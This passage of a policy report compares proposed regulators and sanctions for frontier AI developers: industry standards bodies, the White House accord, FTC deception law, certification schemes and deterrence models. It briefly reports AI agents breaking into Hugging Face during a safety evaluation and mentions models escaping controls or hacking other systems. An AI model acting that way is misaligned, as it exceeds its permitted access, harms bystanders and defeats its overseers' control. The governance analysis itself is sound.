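Three days after Hassabis published, Bloomberg reported, in a story carried by Claims Journal (2026), that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan inside the administration. The proposed regulator would be independent and report to the SEC, as FINRA does, and AI companies and Wall Street firms would jointly set its safety standards. The banks wanted protection from AI-assisted hacking. The AI companies wanted fixed rules after a summer of improvised interventions, including an export-control order that led Anthropic to disable its Fable 5 model.

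The report leaves most questions about enforcement open, including which tests the regulator would run, how it would be funded and what the SEC would do. Thomas considers the SEC an awkward choice. It knows more than any other agency about overseeing industry bodies, but it lacks the technical staff and security clearances to judge whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon. OpenAI and Anthropic were also still private companies in July, so the SEC had less power over them than it has over listed companies.

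The White House drafted an executive order, but Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that it failed to win enough support inside the administration. 李 adds that Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had publicly opposed the effort. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government did anything more.

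An executive order would in any case have been a weak basis for such a body. Thomas thinks only a statute can make membership compulsory and the body's rules binding. He suggests that, in the meantime, the president could sponsor a voluntary body under the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that can protect agreements among companies from antitrust suits. Federal agencies could then buy only from developers that meet the body's standards. A developer that broke the rules would lose government contracts but could still sell to other customers.

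### Thomas's division of labour

Thomas's own design has the clearest series of sanctions. Examiners, who would be separate from the staff who design the tests, would audit a developer's work from the choice of training data to the monitoring of released models. If a developer contested a finding, the two sides would first try to agree on a remedy, and formal hearings would be rare.

The industry body would impose the lighter sanctions, such as extra tests for a borderline model or closer monitoring of a repeat offender. The supervising agency would handle the worst violations and could suspend a released model or levy a large fine. A developer could appeal first to the industry body's board, then to the agency and finally to a federal court. The agency could also punish the industry body for failing to enforce its rules.

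This arrangement would avoid much of the trouble FINRA had in the *Alpine* case, because a public agency would impose the sanctions that could do irreversible damage. But it would be slower than a private body acting alone, unless the agency could suspend a model first and hear the arguments afterwards.

Thomas expects the members to support enforcement because each wants its rivals inspected. The same rule costs some companies more than others, so at least one developer should always benefit from applying it strictly. That's plausible for a single rule, but there would be only five or six members, and each would know that it would be inspected too. They might find it safer to be lenient with one another.

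### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

After the White House effort stalled, the three developers continued on their own. They had been holding working-group meetings since July, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】Anthropic、OpenAI及Google擬合作成立AI產業安全標準機構* (2026), a Hong Kong news report. Altman said he would welcome federal rules, but that the main developers had to set up a standards body even without government support.

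李 gives the fullest list of the planned authority's tasks. It would:

- support tests of models by third parties before release;
- set rules for reporting safety and security incidents;
- spell out what developers must do to keep the voluntary promises they have already made;
- accredit the organisations and individuals that audit developers.

The working group hadn't decided whether the authority should also test models itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the US Commerce Department, already does some of this testing. Some members thought CAISI lacked the resources to keep up and wanted to add tests of their own. The group was also discussing candidates for chief executive, chair and scientific adviser, though it had not yet approached all of them.

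Stan notes that the authority's enforcement powers have not been set out. Accreditation is the only one of the four reported tasks with an obvious sanction, because a body that accredits auditors can usually withdraw the accreditation. That would punish the auditor, and would affect a developer only if it had to find a new auditor or if customers stopped trusting the old auditor's reports. The authority could also publish the names of developers that broke its incident-reporting rules, but no report describes such a plan.

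Membership was equally unsettled. 李 reports that the first round of evaluations was not expected to include Meta or many open-model developers, although the standards could cover them later if their models became capable enough. The founders may have left Meta out, or Meta may have chosen not to join, which seems likely given Zuckerberg's opposition to coordinated standards. Either way, the authority would have little power over one of the largest US developers. If it persuaded OpenAI to withdraw a model, some of OpenAI's customers could move to Meta.

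### The White House accord

Meta did sign the one-page White House accord of 29 September. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. A company monitors its own models during training and use, for example to stop them hacking into other systems. An internal team checks that the monitoring works. An outside auditor assesses both the monitoring and the internal checks, and an independent committee of the company's board receives the reports.

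Under the accord, each company chooses its own auditor, and the results go to the company's board. No central body compares the results or acts on a bad one. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, a critical commentary, notes that the text uses "should" throughout and attaches no consequences to a failure. It also argues that every signatory already had such controls. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83* similarly finds that the commitments go little further than the companies' existing ones.

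The meeting on 3 December set dates for the auditor, the internal team, the minimum standards and the first board review. CNA reports that the companies also agreed to announce by 31 December how they would implement their internal controls. These controls are meant to stop models from getting into digital systems "in unexpected ways".

A missed deadline should be easy to spot, at least when the requirement is to have an auditor or an internal team in place. It will be much harder to tell whether the auditor is any good. Nobody outside the companies has the authority to reject a weak one, although the Standards Authority could eventually supply a list of accredited auditors.

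The accord may matter more for what it leads to. Its text says that turning the commitments into law over time "may make sense", and Crowell & Moring note that a bill before Congress, the FRONTIER Act, already contains many of the same principles. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The Center for AI Safety suggests this could work as the antitrust waiver Amodei wanted. That seems optimistic, because a White House document can't stop private plaintiffs from suing, and Crowell & Moring warn that the meetings may raise antitrust concerns.

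### How the FTC could punish a broken promise

A voluntary promise can have legal consequences. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. Under the FTC's long-standing test, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning it is likely to affect what they buy or do.

The FTC has already used this power against Google, which paid $22.5 million in 2012 after the FTC accused it of misleading users of Apple's Safari browser about tracking cookies. One of the charges was that Google had falsely claimed to follow the code of the Network Advertising Initiative, an industry group. No law required Google to adopt the code, but the law did require its public claim of compliance to be true.

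The FTC could treat promises about AI safety in the same way. Suppose a developer tells customers that an independent auditor monitors its models, but it has never hired one. That's a false statement about the present, and a bank choosing between two AI suppliers might well rely on it. The FTC would have a harder case if the developer had missed the December deadline and admitted it. A promise isn't deceptive just because circumstances change, although it may be if the company never intended to keep it. A case is also harder to make when the promise uses words such as "should" and "aim".

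The FTC's penalties also start low and escalate. It usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement unless the company has broken a specific rule or an earlier order. Instead, it normally negotiates an order that bans the conduct and often requires outside assessments for 20 years. If the company violates the order, the FTC can seek penalties of more than $50,000 for each violation. Facebook agreed to an order over its privacy promises in 2011 and paid $5 billion for violating it eight years later. Google's 2012 payment also followed an earlier order.

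On 30 September 2026, an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. AI Central reported that the investigation concerns what the companies disclosed about a series of incidents involving AI agents and how they tried to contain those agents. It also reported that the FTC planned to demand documents and compel testimony from executives at OpenAI and Anthropic, and from METR, a nonprofit that had examined several of the incidents. The FTC may close the investigation without bringing a case.

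Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, is one of the four officials leading the task force that agreed the accord's deadlines with the companies. He could connect the voluntary scheme to an agency with enforcement powers, but he might hesitate to bring cases against companies over an arrangement that the president has praised. A developer can also reduce its exposure to deception claims by promising less, or by changing its published policy before it changes its conduct. Heavy use of deception law could discourage companies from making specific promises.

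### Ball's scheme: lose the certificate, lose the legal protection

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a voluntary certification scheme for developers. A government commission would license private certifiers, which would write safety standards and audit developers once a year. A certified developer would receive a safe harbour from tort liability (legal responsibility for injury or damage) when a customer misuses its model.

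For example, a criminal might use a certified model to write software that shuts down a hospital's computers. The hospital could sue the criminal but not the developer. If the certifier then found that the developer had abandoned its safeguards, it could withdraw the certificate, and victims of a later attack could sue the developer.

The protection wouldn't cover a developer that had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. It also wouldn't apply if the developer's own model escaped from a test and caused damage without any customer's involvement. As an alternative, Ball suggests that above some threshold, such as $500 million in property damage, the protection could end or shrink to a presumption that the developer took reasonable care, which a plaintiff could rebut.

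Ball wants several certifiers to compete, partly to keep costs down and partly to find out which methods work. Developers may then all choose the most lenient certifier, so he proposes a second, much heavier sanction. If the commission finds a certifier negligent, it can revoke the certifier's licence, and every developer that the certifier covers then loses its protection. A careful developer would therefore avoid a lax certifier that also covers careless developers.

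Ball admits that this is a "blunt instrument". There are only a handful of frontier developers, so two or three might share a certifier, and revoking its licence would expose them all to lawsuits for one developer's failure. The commission would be under great pressure not to revoke it. Ball also doesn't include an appeal for developers that lose their certificates, although they could presumably apply to another certifier.

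The certificate's value to a developer depends on how courts would rule without it. If judges usually ruled that a developer isn't responsible for a criminal's use of its model, losing the safe harbour would be a weak sanction. Ball thinks developers' liability could be enormous because almost any misuse of a general-purpose intelligence is foreseeable. He compares AI to the telephone network, where victims of fraud can't sue the phone company. But the safe harbour would leave victims of misuse with no claim against a certified developer, even if better safeguards would have prevented the harm, unless the developer's conduct was bad enough to forfeit the protection.

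### What California and Illinois let someone revoke

A version of this idea reached the California legislature as SB 813. In its 2025 form, the bill let the state attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models. A developer could still sell a model in California without a certificate, but a developer with a certified model would get some protection in injury lawsuits. A certifier could withdraw its approval of a model, and the attorney general could revoke the certifier's designation.

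AB 1405 dealt only with auditors. Its 2025 version required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency before carrying out certain audits, and let the public report their misconduct. Crowell & Moring reported in October 2026 that California had just enacted laws creating a process for validating AI auditors. Later amendments may have changed the details of both bills, but a validation process affects the auditor first. An auditor that lost its status would lose business, and the developer it had audited would have to find a replacement.

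Illinois's SB 315 instead places the duty on the developer, which must undergo an annual compliance audit. This is weaker than requiring the developer to pass the audit. Skipping it would break the law, but a critical report doesn't by itself take a model off the market the way a revoked licence would.

### RAND's four models

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a report from the US research organisation RAND, compares several of these approaches. It draws on a study of seven US compliance schemes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and on interviews with experts in government and industry. The report is about getting developers to protect their models from theft, misuse and tampering, which is a narrower subject than AI safety as a whole. It describes four possible arrangements.

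1. **Government-enforced standards.** Congress creates an agency that inspects developers of high-risk models. It can order a developer to correct a fault, impose rising penalties, suspend operations and publicise violations.
2. **Authorisation for federal use.** A developer needs government approval before federal agencies can buy its models. The government can suspend or revoke the approval, which costs the developer its federal customers.
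3. **Industry-led certification.** A consortium certifies developers that volunteer, using outside auditors, and lists them in a public register. It can suspend or remove a developer and publish the reason.
4. **Self-regulation with government help.** Developers choose their own practices while the government shares intelligence and expertise. Nobody has formal sanctions.

Mitch and colleagues rate the first arrangement high for both security and likely compliance, and the third "medium-low" for both. They expect an industry consortium to set lenient requirements, because strict ones would discourage developers from joining. But they think companies that help write the rules may follow them more willingly. These ratings are expert judgements drawn from other industries, not measurements of AI developers' behaviour.

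The Standards Authority would resemble the third arrangement if it kept a register of developers and could remove them from it. Without that power, it would be closer to the fourth. The second may be the most practical, because RAND's version relies on federal purchasing rules and needs no new body to license the whole industry. Its effect would depend on how much a developer values government business.

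### A federal agency or an industry body

Amodei agrees with Hassabis about testing, but in a June essay, TechCentral reports, he argued for a government agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, with legal authority to block unsafe models. Such an agency could act against developers that hadn't joined an industry body. It also wouldn't depend on competitors to vote against one another, and it would avoid the constitutional objections to private regulators. Morgan (2026), a lawyer at the Washington Legal Foundation, argues in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI* that FINRA itself is unconstitutional, so Congress shouldn't copy it. The *Alpine* ruling did not go that far.

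Supporters of an industry body reply that a federal agency would be too slow and too poorly staffed. *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026), an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, argues that frontier AI moves faster than ordinary federal rulemaking. Thomas estimates that good AI engineers cost about $1 million a year each. Congress could in theory let an agency pay that, but he doubts that it would. He also argues that an agency can no longer be relied on for independent judgement, because the president can now remove the leaders of independent agencies at will but would have no such power over a private board.

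Both replies concern routine testing and inspection. They don't show that a private body should hold the heaviest sanctions, which Thomas gives to a public agency. His design and Amodei's are therefore more alike than one would expect from their labels. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* falls somewhere between them, building on CAISI's existing tests and on the state laws in California, New York and Illinois.

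The main advantage of an industry body is that companies can start one without Congress. But a body started that way would lack the power to block a model's release, which Amodei considers necessary.

### Whether companies should coordinate at all

Under the White House accord, "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", according to the Center for AI Safety. This is close to Zuckerberg's view that each company should answer for its own products.

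This approach avoids the risk of a cartel and makes clear whom to blame when something goes wrong. It works best when the people harmed are the company's own customers, who can leave. In July, though, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and code, during a safety evaluation. Hugging Face was a bystander and couldn't have protected itself by choosing a safer AI supplier. A company that delays a model to prevent such harm also bears the whole cost of the delay, while rivals gain customers. In RAND's case studies, the public agencies and industry groups that set up those compliance schemes did so because they thought market forces alone were insufficient.

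Some writers support self-regulation without going as far as Zuckerberg. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the Cato Institute, Londono (2026) discusses a voluntary document from the White House and leading AI companies, which he calls the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". He considers it in many ways a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation, but thinks it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

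### Who pays the examiners

In September 2026, former Treasury official Graham Steele drew on financial history to make another objection for the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank. Financial regulators' experience does give reasons for caution. Before the 2008 crisis, banks paid the rating agencies that judged their securities, which the Council on Foreign Relations sees as the closest parallel to AI companies funding their own evaluators.

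FINRA's record is also mixed. Kahn quotes Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, who says that its fines are too low and that some large brokerages find an occasional multimillion-dollar fine cheaper than proper compliance. Kahn also cites SLCG Economic Consulting, which looked at the first year in which FINRA could label high-risk firms as "restricted". FINRA restricted none, but SLCG found at least 13 that seemed to qualify. SLCG advises law firms in securities disputes, so it isn't neutral, but that doesn't easily explain why FINRA restricted no firms.

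Thomas proposes keeping the industry's money but weakening each company's control over it. He would charge the companies that sell computing power, which would pass the cost on to all their customers, so no developer could threaten to withhold its share. He also wants independent board members to outnumber industry members by two or three.

The Council on Foreign Relations would go further and split the funding by task. Companies could pay for shared testing equipment, but only non-industry money would fund decisions about what counts as "safe". This would give better protection where influence matters most, but it would depend on sponsors outside the industry, who might prove less reliable than the developers. The Council also points out that developers currently decide which models outsiders may test and on what terms. However the testing is funded, even an honest examiner might see only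 what the company chooses to show.

### The fear of shutting out open models

Developers that publish their models for anyone to download have particular reason to worry about a body founded by three companies that mainly sell access to closed models. Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading US developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. The Straits Times reports that he accepts the need for AI guardrails but disputes who should write them and whose interests they protect. AI Central shares Sacks's objection about compliance costs, since the signatories would already comply if Congress turned the accord's four layers into law.

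Hassabis would exempt models below the frontier and give open-source developers seats on the board. Thomas would keep companies that deploy open models out of the industry body. The supervising agency would instead set their rules, test open models at public expense and keep a register of those cleared for use. A company that deployed one would have to declare that it hadn't weakened the model's safeguards.

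These measures deal with bias and cost, but even a perfectly fair board would face a technical problem. As Ball notes, anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can often remove its safeguards with little computing power. An open model that passes a test may lose its safeguards within days, while a closed model is likely to keep them when customers use it. A body that tested only a model's behaviour on the day of release would miss this danger, but requiring safeguards that users can't remove might exclude every open model above the threshold.

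No sanction can recall the copies of an open model after release, so any useful decision about the model has to come before then. This makes the choice of board members more important.

### The sanctions compared

In the table, "not specified" means that neither the designers nor reports of their plans have named one.

| Design | Who tests or audits | What a developer could suffer | Who hears appeals | Backstop |
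|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis, first stage | The standards body, with federal agencies | Nothing formal | Not specified | Federal oversight, agency unnamed |
| Hassabis, later stage | The same | No US deployment for a model that fails | Not specified | Federal oversight, agency unnamed |
| Treasury plan | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | The SEC |
| Thomas | The industry body's examiners | Extra tests or monitoring; suspension or fines from the agency | The board, then the agency, then a federal court | The supervising agency |
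| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Third parties; possibly the authority itself | Not specified | Not specified | None planned |
| White House accord | The company's own team and an auditor it hires | Nothing under the accord | None | The FTC, if a public claim is deceptive |
| Amodei's agency | Not specified | A blocked release | Not specified | The agency itself is the public authority |
| Ball | A licensed private certifier | Loss of protection from lawsuits | Not specified | A commission that can revoke the certifier's licence |
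| RAND, government-enforced standards | Government inspectors | Rising penalties; suspension of operations | Not specified | The agency itself is the public authority |
| RAND, federal authorisation | Third-party assessors | Loss of federal customers | Not specified | Federal purchasing rules |
| RAND, industry certification | Third-party auditors | Published violation; suspension; loss of certificate | A disputes committee | None |

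## When a ladder of sanctions deters: the theory

Most of the bodies proposed for frontier AI would have either no formal sanction or a single severe one, such as keeping a model off the US market. Ayres and Braithwaite argue in *Responsive Regulation* that firms doubt that a regulator with only one drastic sanction will ever use it, so they have little reason to listen to its requests. They propose an enforcement pyramid, which gives the regulator milder sanctions to use first.

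### Why start with persuasion

Part of the argument comes from game theory. *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement* (Scholz, 1984) treats regulation as a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which both players do better if both cooperate than if both cheat, but each can gain in any one round by cheating. The firm wants low costs and the regulator wants compliance. The regulator does well by playing "tit for tat". It is lenient while the firm cooperates, punishes the firm when it cheats, and becomes lenient again once it complies. A firm that cheats therefore gains for one round and is then punished until it complies.

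Braithwaite arrived at the same strategy through fieldwork in nursing homes, coal mines and drug companies. Many managers told him that they cared about patients or miners as well as profit, and he sometimes saw them spend money on compliance even when they faced almost no risk of a penalty. He concluded that firms that care only about profit will exploit a regulator that only persuades. He also concluded that a regulator that treats every firm as a cheat insults managers who meant to comply, and some of them start looking for loopholes. Tit for tat suits both kinds of firm, which helps because an inspector often can't tell them apart.

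Persuasion also costs less than litigation, and it works better in industries where the technology changes faster than anyone can rewrite detailed rules. It brings inspectors information too. Braithwaite watched mine safety managers take an inspector aside, point out a hazard that head office had refused to pay to fix, and ask the inspector to insist on a repair. An AI developer's safety staff might do the same with an inspector they trusted.

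In the example pyramid in *Responsive Regulation*, criminal prosecution comes between fines and suspension. A private body can't prosecute anyone, so it would have to fill that gap with conditions on a firm's business. Escalation also addresses a weakness of simple tit for tat by increasing the sanction the longer a firm delays. If delay brought no added penalty, the firm would do well to haggle, because at worst it would postpone the expense of complying and at best it would win a concession.

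Ayres and Braithwaite expect a heavier top sanction to push more of the regulator's work down to the bottom of the ladder. They call a regulator that speaks softly and holds great power in reserve a "benign big gun". An earlier study of 96 Australian agencies had found a group that fitted this description. The Reserve Bank could take over a bank and the Broadcasting Tribunal could shut down a station, but agencies in this group hardly ever used such powers. That fits the theory, but the study couldn't measure how well firms obeyed these agencies, and some of the agencies may have been too timid to act.

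### What a sanction has to cost

Economists usually ask a narrower question, which is whether breaking the rule pays. Heyes (2000), in *Implementing Environmental Regulation*, sets out the standard model: a firm complies if compliance costs no more than the chance of an inspection multiplied by the fine. For an industry body it helps to split the chance of punishment in two, because the body may find a breach and then do nothing about it. A sanction deters when

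p × q × L ≥ g

where p is the chance that the body detects the breach, q is the chance that it then imposes the sanction, L is the loss the sanction causes and g is what the firm gains from the breach.

A hypothetical developer has annual revenue of $48 billion and would gain $0.8 billion by skipping the 30-day safety review that the industry body requires before each release. Suppose first that the penalty is a fine of 3% of annual revenue, or $1.44 billion, and that the body always imposes it when it catches an offender (so q is 1). The fine deters the developer only if p, the probability of being caught, is at least 0.8 ÷ 1.44, or about 0.56. A body that catches half of all skipped reviews would therefore fail to deter this developer, even though it fines every offender it catches.

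A 30-day suspension that costs the developer a month's revenue, $4 billion, deters if p × q is at least 0.2. If the body detects half of all breaches, the developer must expect it to go through with the suspension at least 40% of the time. The last row of the table adds removal from the register, assuming that this would cost a full year's revenue.

| Sanction | Loss (L) | Smallest p × q that deters | Smallest q if p is 0.5 |
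|---|---|---|---|
| Fine of 3% of revenue | $1.44 billion | 0.56 | None; even a certain fine is too small |
| 30-day suspension | $4 billion | 0.20 | 40% |
| Removal from the register | $48 billion | 0.017 | About 3% |

On these numbers, the threat of removal would deter a developer if it believed that the body would expel just one in thirty detected offenders, but it may doubt that the body would expel even that many.

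The results are sensitive to g. If a rival were about to release a similar model, skipping the review might be worth $2 billion. A fine of $1.44 billion could not then deter the developer, however good the inspectors were, and a suspension would do so only if p × q were at least 0.5. The loss from a suspension is also uncertain. It would be less than a month's revenue if customers had paid for the year in advance, and more if they left for good. Damage to the developer's reputation would add to the loss. Executives whose companies had been through public scandals told Braithwaite and a colleague that they valued the company's good name for its own sake, even where the scandal had done little damage to profits.

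A body can't solve the problem just by making L very large. Heyes explains that statutes and politics often cap fines, and that no firm can pay more than it owns. Some companies limit what they can lose by putting their riskiest work in a subsidiary with few assets. Very heavy penalties can also discourage firms from reporting their own accidents. If the fine for an oil spill is ruinous, a tanker captain may keep quiet and hope that nobody traces the oil, which delays the clean-up. A developer that expected to lose its registration over any dangerous incident would have the same reason to stay silent about a model that had escaped its controls.

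The gaps between penalties also matter, because a firm that has already decided to break a rule will consider only the extra penalty for breaking it more badly. If an industry body expelled developers for skipping part of a review, a developer that had skipped part would lose nothing more by skipping the rest.

### Why the threat weakens against a large firm

The inspectors' skill largely determines p, but q depends on what punishing the firm would cost the body and everyone else.

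A large developer can afford a long legal fight. In the example, once the body has detected the breach, lawyers who cut the chance of suspension from 40% to 20% would save the developer $800 million on average, so it could sensibly spend hundreds of millions on them. If the developer also pays a third of the body's budget, the people deciding whether to suspend it may be risking their own jobs. If hospitals and banks rely on its models, they will ask for an exemption and probably deserve one.

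Many of the things that increase a developer's loss from a suspension also make the suspension harder for the body to impose. A developer with more customers has a larger L and a smaller q, so the product of the two may hardly change. *Really Responsive Regulation* (Baldwin and Black, 2008) gives the example of revoking a major utility's licence, a sanction so severe that nobody believes the threat. Audit regulators have a similar difficulty with the Big Four firms.

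A narrower suspension might be more believable. If the body stopped the developer only from taking on new customers, existing hospital customers would keep their service, so the body would have one less reason to back down. But the loss might fall to $2 billion. With p at 0.5, the developer would then have to expect the sanction 80% of the time to be deterred, which is a high figure.

A lack of mid-level sanctions makes the problem worse. Ayres and Braithwaite imagine five offences of rising seriousness and a regulator with only two penalties, suited to the third and fourth. Both penalties are too harsh for the two mildest offences, so those go unpunished. The worst offence gets a penalty that the public considers too light, and a bold firm may find the offence worth committing. Television regulators have been in this position when their only real power was to take a station off the air,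 which was unthinkable for any ordinary breach.

A middle sanction can make the invented developer much easier to deter. With p at 0.5 and no other penalty, it had to expect the suspension 40% of the time to be deterred. Suppose the body always imposes the $1.44 billion fine and sometimes adds the suspension. The fine alone has an expected cost of $0.72 billion, $0.08 billion short of the gain, so the suspension has to follow only 4% of the time to make up the difference.

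Middle sanctions can also raise q itself. A board that has already warned a developer, published a finding and imposed a fine can point to that record when it defends a suspension to judges, customers and its other members, rather than having to justify the whole decision at once.

The first attempt to use the top sanction is especially risky. Ayres and Braithwaite think one famous success can persuade an entire industry that a regulator will enforce its rules, but losing in court or backing down under political pressure can destroy that impression just as fast. FINRA could withstand its setback against Alpine because it had expelled hundreds of other firms over the years. A body with five members might attempt one expulsion in its first decade. If it lost, the developers would have no other case to judge its resolve by.

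### Closer scrutiny as a penalty

Firms sometimes obey rules even when fines are trivial. Heyes reports that environmental officials in Connecticut issued notices for about 800 violations in an average year but imposed a penalty in only 21 cases. The average penalty was $221, or about $6 when spread over all known violations. Yet American firms seemed to comply with environmental rules much of the time.

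The economist Winston Harrington offered an explanation in 1988. In his model, the regulator sorts firms into two groups. It rarely inspects firms in the first group and fines violations lightly, but it inspects the second group more often and fines violations heavily. A firm caught breaking the rules in the first group moves to the second, and a firm found complying in the second group has a chance of moving back.

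Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, give a numerical example of how this works. Compliance costs a firm 200 a round. A firm in the lightly watched group faces a 20% chance of inspection and a fine of 50, while a firm in the closely watched group faces a 50% chance and a fine of 300. A closely watched firm that passes an inspection has a 90% chance of returning to the lightly watched group. Costs in the next round count for 90% as much as costs in the current one.

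A firm under close watch pays 150 on average if it breaks the rule and 200 if it complies, so in a single round it would break the rule. But complying also gives it a 45% chance of moving to the other group. Over the long run, a firm that complies whenever it is under close watch expects total costs of about 877 from that point, compared with 1,500 for a firm that never complies. The firm therefore complies even though complying costs more than the expected fine, an effect economists call leverage.

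The chance of returning to light treatment gives a firm under close watch an incentive to comply. If passing an inspection brings only a 10% chance of return, complying under close watch costs the firm about 1,737 over the long run. Never complying costs 1,500, so the firm doesn't comply. Ayres and Braithwaite recommend easing off when a firm reforms, to strengthen its commitment to the rules. Harrington's model supports the same policy for a firm that cares only about money.

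In this model, however, the firm still breaks the rules whenever it is in the lightly watched group. With these numbers, it complies only while under close watch, which is about 31% of the time. That rate might be acceptable for filing paperwork on time, but it would be poor for testing whether an AI model can help someone build a biological weapon.

A regulator could add a third group for repeat offenders and never let them out. Cason and Gangadharan note that this can cut violations dramatically, but only if inspectors make no mistakes. If inspectors sometimes find fault with innocent firms, every firm eventually ends up in the third group. Safety tests for AI models will surely produce some false alarms, so a register of five developers would need a way for them to leave that group.

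Other economists have questioned how far the model applies. Harrington assumed identical firms with known compliance costs, and Raymond (1999), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, shows that Harrington's results may not hold without those assumptions. No industry body knows exactly what a safety review costs Google or Anthropic. Shimshack and Ward (2018) doubt that a regulator with little money should, as a general rule, punish a frequent offender's next violation more harshly than an occasional offender's. If the occasional offender responds more strongly to enforcement, targeting that firm may be a better use of the money.

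Heyes and Rickman (1999), in *Regulatory dealing*, explain the Connecticut pattern differently. Suppose a firm faces two rules, each costing 15 to obey, and the largest possible fine for breaking either is 10. It will break both and pay 20 in fines. If the regulator agrees to overlook one breach in return for compliance with the other rule, the firm will obey that rule, because 15 is less than 20. An industry body could make such a bargain by tolerating late reports from a developer that submits every model for testing. But some developers would have obeyed both rules without the bargain, and it would lead them to comply less.

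Harrington's idea still suits AI developers, because closer scrutiny can be expensive without interrupting anyone's service. Suppose a breach lengthened the invented developer's next two reviews from 30 days to 90. If each extra 30 days cost it $0.8 billion, the total would be $3.2 billion, close to the cost of the suspension. An industry body would find this much easier to impose, since hospitals could keep using the existing models. If the body lengthened the reviews after every breach it detected, it would need to detect only a quarter of all breaches to deter them. FINRA's restrictions on high-risk brokers work similarly, with relief for firms whose records improve. For AI, though, someone would still need the power to stop a developer that ignored the longer reviews.

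### Why an industry body enforces laxly

The argument so far assumes that the industry body wants firms to comply. *Self-Regulation and Government Oversight* (DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty, 2005) drops that assumption. In its model, a self-regulatory organisation (SRO) decides how often to investigate whether its members are cheating customers and how heavily to punish those it catches. The members then compete for customers. The SRO aims to benefit its members as much as possible, and it investigates less often than customers would like.

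Honest members may not want strict enforcement, even though it attracts customers, because lax enforcement can keep their fees high. In a simplified example, suppose a broker can steal $100 from a client but loses both the money and his fee if caught. If investigators catch 80% of thieves, a fee of $25 is just enough to keep him honest, because stealing would give him a 20% chance of $125, which is also worth $25 on average. If they catch only half, the fee has to be $100. Clients who understand this won't hire a cheaper broker, because he would have reason to rob them. Lax enforcement therefore keeps fees higher even though the brokers compete and never agree on a price.

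DeMarzo and colleagues then add a government agency that can run its own investigations. The members would rather deal with their own body, so the body increases its enforcement just enough to keep the agency from stepping in. The agency may rarely have to act. *Self-Regulatory Organizations under the Shadow of Governmental Oversight*, a later laboratory test of the theory, restates its prediction that government oversight can largely remove the members' market power even when the agency is less efficient than the industry body.

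The industry body therefore depends on the backstop in its ordinary work, not only in emergencies. If Congress cut the agency's staff, the industry body would have less agency action to pre-empt and would also enforce less strictly. The model gives little reason for confidence in the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which has no such agency above it.

The model doesn't fit AI exactly. Its customers know that they might be cheated and choose their contracts accordingly. A bystander harmed by an AI system, as Hugging Face was by OpenAI's agents, has no contract to adjust, so the members have even less reason to support strict enforcement. Rivalry gives them more reason to support it. Thomas expects each developer to want the others inspected, whereas DeMarzo and colleagues' SRO pursues its members' common interest. It is hard to tell from theory alone which effect is stronger among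 five companies.

Ayres and Braithwaite describe a similar threat to a whole industry. The government first lets the industry regulate itself. If that fails, it moves to "enforced self-regulation", in which firms write their own rules but the state approves and enforces them. The next stage is ordinary government rules with penalties at the regulator's discretion, and the last is rules with automatic penalties. An industry that fears the next stage has a reason to discipline members whose misconduct might bring it on. The White House put AI developers at the first stage in 2026 when it told them to agree on standards among themselves. Their effort will depend partly on whether they expect Congress or an agency to step in if they fail.

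An industry body can also do harm by weakening other checks. *Reputations, Investigations and Self Regulation*, a later paper by DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty (2007), compares investigations with reputational penalties. It finds that investigations by a self-regulatory organization can crowd out those penalties and leave customers worse off. For example, a bank that sees a developer on an approved register might stop checking the developer's safety record itself.

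Ayres and Braithwaite would give public interest groups a formal role in the regulatory process to guard against regulators growing too close to firms. These groups would see what the regulator sees and could object to a lenient deal. Critics cited by Baldwin and Black warn that such groups may become unelected "shadow regulators", and that people will argue over whom they represent. Both problems would arise in AI, since some groups worry mainly about catastrophe and others about bias, jobs or the companies' power.

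### When the first breach is the disaster

A regulator can escalate sanctions only if it gets a second chance to act. Baldwin and Black object that when the potential harm is catastrophic, the regulator may be unable to work up through the sanctions and may have to start near the top. A warning letter is no use once a developer has published the weights of a dangerous model. Deterrence also fails in such a case if the damage would exceed everything the company owns.

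Ayres and Braithwaite concede that threats won't move a firm that behaves irrationally, and that the regulator must then be able to stop it from operating. Braithwaite later revised the approach to match the response to the type of firm. As Baldwin and Black describe it, the regulator still negotiates first, but then uses dialogue with well-meaning firms, deterrence with calculating ones and loss of licence for incompetent or irrational ones.

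For AI, it makes more sense to base sanctions on the harm a breach could do than on the firm's character, because a well-meaning developer can release a dangerous model by mistake. An industry body can first respond to a late incident report with a letter, but it should immediately stop the release of an untested frontier model. Acting before release is better protection. Gunningham and Grabosky's *Smart Regulation* (1998) recommends screening in advance where punishment afterwards would come too late. The second stage of Hassabis's plan would screen models this way by requiring them to pass its tests before deployment.

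The objection therefore rules out escalation for only one class of breach. Even with a mandatory test before release, a regulator would need graduated penalties for developers that mislead the testers, report incidents late or weaken their safeguards afterwards.

### Compliance for show

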